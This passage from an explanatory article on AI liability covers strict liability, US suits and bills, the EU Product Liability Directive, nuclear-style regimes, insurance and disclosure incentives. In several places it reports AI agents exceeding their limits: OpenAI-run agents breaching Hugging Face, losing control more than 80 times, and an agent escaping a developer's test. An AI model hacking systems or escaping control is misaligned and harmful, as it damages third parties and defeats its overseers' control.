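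AI companies object that responsibility is harder to assign when models are unpredictable or open-source, according to McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*. Unpredictability is a poor argument against strict liability, which exists for activities that people cannot make safe through ordinary care. The open-source objection is stronger, because a developer cannot vet the people who download its model, charge them for the risk or stop them from removing its safeguards. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes reducing the developer's liability when someone else removes the safeguards, and increasing that of the deployer or user.

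Bills in Rhode Island and New York take a similar approach. As Weil summarises them, the developer would be liable however careful it had been, but only if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model had intended the harm or been negligent. If a company that adapted the model was negligent and has no money, the victim would have to prove that the developer was negligent too, or bear the loss.

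### Vendors and users in American courts

Courts are already deciding which company in a chain a victim can sue. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the case of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

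The court found it plausible that employers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which would make Workday their agent, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). It did not accept that Workday was an employment agency. In June 2026 it also allowed disability claims alleging that the software may use signs such as gaps in employment, the law firm FMG reports. These rulings let the case continue but do not establish that the software discriminated.

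If the agent theory succeeds, a vendor will have a reason to look for unfairness across all its customers, which no single employer can do. Employers may also be at risk, since the court ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, and SGR's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns of joint liability, disputes over who must reimburse whom, and further claims against employers.

A Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling on 4 August moved responsibility in the other direction. Perplexity makes a browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon claimed that this broke federal and Californian laws against unauthorised access to computers, and a lower court barred the assistant from Amazon's site. The appeals court lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court considered the user to be the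 one who had accessed Amazon's computers. The case goes back to the lower court, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the decision depends on the facts presented.

If other courts follow this reasoning, anti-hacking laws will give developers less reason to check what their agents do on other people's websites. The risk will fall on users, who generally know least about how an agent works. But the ruling may offer developers little protection in cases like the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, with no outside customer.

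### New suits and bills

Hugging Face's chief executive said in July that the company would not take legal action for the time being. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its suit does not depend on Hugging Face's decision. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab had identified.

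The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If each of the 80 known incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is what the single check in the example costs. A court could count violations differently. The larger threat is probably the state's demand, described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

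Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The claims include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026), so the case could test both approaches. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued under California's computer-access law. Dickinson Wright points out that such laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

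Two bills in Congress would give developers and deployers separate duties:

| Bill | Developer liable if | Operator or deployer liable if |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (2026) | It knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, and did not install reasonable safeguards | It knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Its system causes harm through a defective design, a missing warning or a similar fault | It substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it |

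The first bill also provides for criminal liability, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The second would treat AI systems as products and let individuals sue, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits* explains. Neither appears to have passed.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has already adopted strict liability for defective software in its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the text from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December", but some legal guides still give the old wording.

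A claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Directive covers software whether it is installed or used over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable.

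The claimant may also have a choice of defendants, including the maker of the finished product, the maker of a defective component and any company that has substantially modified the product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative can be liable alongside it. Mondaq's *Who’s Liable Now?* describes the aim as ensuring that consumers can always find at least one accountable party. Liability can be joint and several, and a contract between companies cannot limit what they owe the injured person.

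For example, a French company might sell a health app that runs on an American model, and the app's advice might injure a user. The user could sue the French company, which could then try to recover the money from the American developer if the model was at fault. So the French company has a reason to ask for the developer's test results before it signs a contract. It has less reason if the component comes from a very small software firm, because the two companies may agree that the small firm will not have to reimburse it.

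The rules on evidence help claimants show what went wrong inside a company. If a claimant presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* explains that courts will presume a defect if the defendant does not comply, or if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if its own software update caused the defect.

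But the Directive lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use for work. Hugging Face and Services Australia, which are organisations, could not have claimed, and neither could the seasonal workers in the bank example, because a refused loan is not one of these harms.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to bring negligence claims over a wider range of losses. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Such claims now depend mostly on national law.

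The Product Liability Directive also needs national legislation to take effect. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while 12 countries had prepared drafts. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). One private party normally cannot sue another under a directive until their country has put it into national law, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules until then.

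The national laws will differ on a defence that developers of frontier models are likely to use often. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Finland will not allow this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products, so the same fault could lead to compensation in one country but not the other.

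Britain may follow the EU. Its Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products. It is taking comments until 14 January 2027 and does not expect to issue a final report until late that year.

### Which court, and which law?

A European who can sue an importer at home avoids most of the difficulties of a cross-border claim. Other victims first have to find a court that will hear the case. Courts in the defendant's home country usually will, and courts where the damage occurred often will too. The court then has to decide whose law applies. EU courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, while the rules vary among American states.

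If the developer has no money or property where the victim won the case, the victim must ask a court elsewhere to enforce the judgment. EU countries enforce one another's judgments almost automatically. In the United States, state law largely governs whether foreign judgments are enforced, and a state court can refuse if the foreign court had no proper jurisdiction over the defendant.

After the Medicare breach, for example, Australia could try suing OpenAI in California, where the company has its headquarters, but it would have to litigate there, perhaps under foreign law. Or it could sue at home, where the server was, and then ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment. Contracts can narrow the options further. The bank in country C may have agreed to sue its vendor only in country B, although the applicants it refused have made no such agreement. The Paris Declaration leaves these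 questions open.

### What the nuclear conventions did

Governments have agreed who is liable for many nuclear accidents and which courts hear the claims. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear plant strictly liable, generally up to a limit, and require it to have insurance or other funds to pay. Normally, only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims, and other members must recognise their judgments. Since 2022, the revised Paris Convention has set the operator's minimum liability for an ordinary nuclear plant at €700 million.

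This is close to the opposite of shared liability. Victims cannot claim against a company that supplied a faulty valve, and the operator can recover money from the supplier only in narrow circumstances, such as when their contract provides for it. The arrangement makes sense for a nuclear plant because the operator controls the site and can insist on inspecting what it buys.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports similar rules for AI developers, with strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. These rules would suit the case of an agent that escapes from a developer's own test, since the developer is plainly the operator. But they would not suit the loan model, because if only the original developer were liable, the bank and the vendor would have less reason to check how the model treated seasonal workers, which only they are in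 a position to find out.

A legal limit on liability also has the same drawback as a cap in a contract. A developer that could cause $100 billion of damage but would owe at most $1 billion has to consider only 1 per cent of the worst loss. And the conventions bind only countries that join them. The Soviet Union belonged to neither at the time of Chernobyl, and the United States and China are not members of either today.

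Compulsory insurance could be useful even without the other rules. In the running example, an insurer that covered the whole $100m loss would need about $2m to cover the risk without the check and $1m with it. If it passed on the difference as a discount, the developer would run the $0.4m check. This works only if the insurer can verify that the developer ran it. If the insurer charged everyone the same price, insured developers would have even less reason to be careful. This may already be happening to some extent, because insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, and the prices of those policies may not reflect how well a company tests its models.

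Weil wants insurance requirements to begin when a developer first uses a model internally, since the Hugging Face breach happened before any release. He accepts that some risks are too large for insurers, or could cause too many losses at once. For those he proposes punitive damages. A developer whose conduct could have led to a much larger, uninsurable loss would pay more than the harm it caused. This would preserve some incentive to avoid such losses, but juries would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that did not happen.

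### Does liability discourage disclosure?

KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, and that the company told the attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. The state says this figure was higher than any the company had made public, and also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The case therefore doesn't show that full openness leads to a lawsuit, though other developers may still conclude that it is safer to say less.

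Developers still have an incentive to stay silent. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has done $5m of damage to a company that does not know who was responsible. If the developer comes forward, it pays $5m. If it says nothing and has a 20 per cent chance of being found out, it pays $1m on average. Coming forward would be cheaper only if the extra penalty for concealment exceeded $20m, because 20 per cent of $25m is $5m. Liability rules that cover only the damage will therefore encourage silence whenever the victim is unlikely to identify the developer, as in the Hugging Face breach. A duty to notify the victim needs its own penalty, which has to be larger when discovery is less likely.

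The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how hard a company looks for problems. Under negligence, as with deployers' monitoring duties in the EU, a company's careful records can become evidence against it. Under strict liability, the company owes compensation whether or not it knew about the danger, so it gains less from not knowing. It would still have a reason to hide accidents from victims, but it would have more reason to find dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt.
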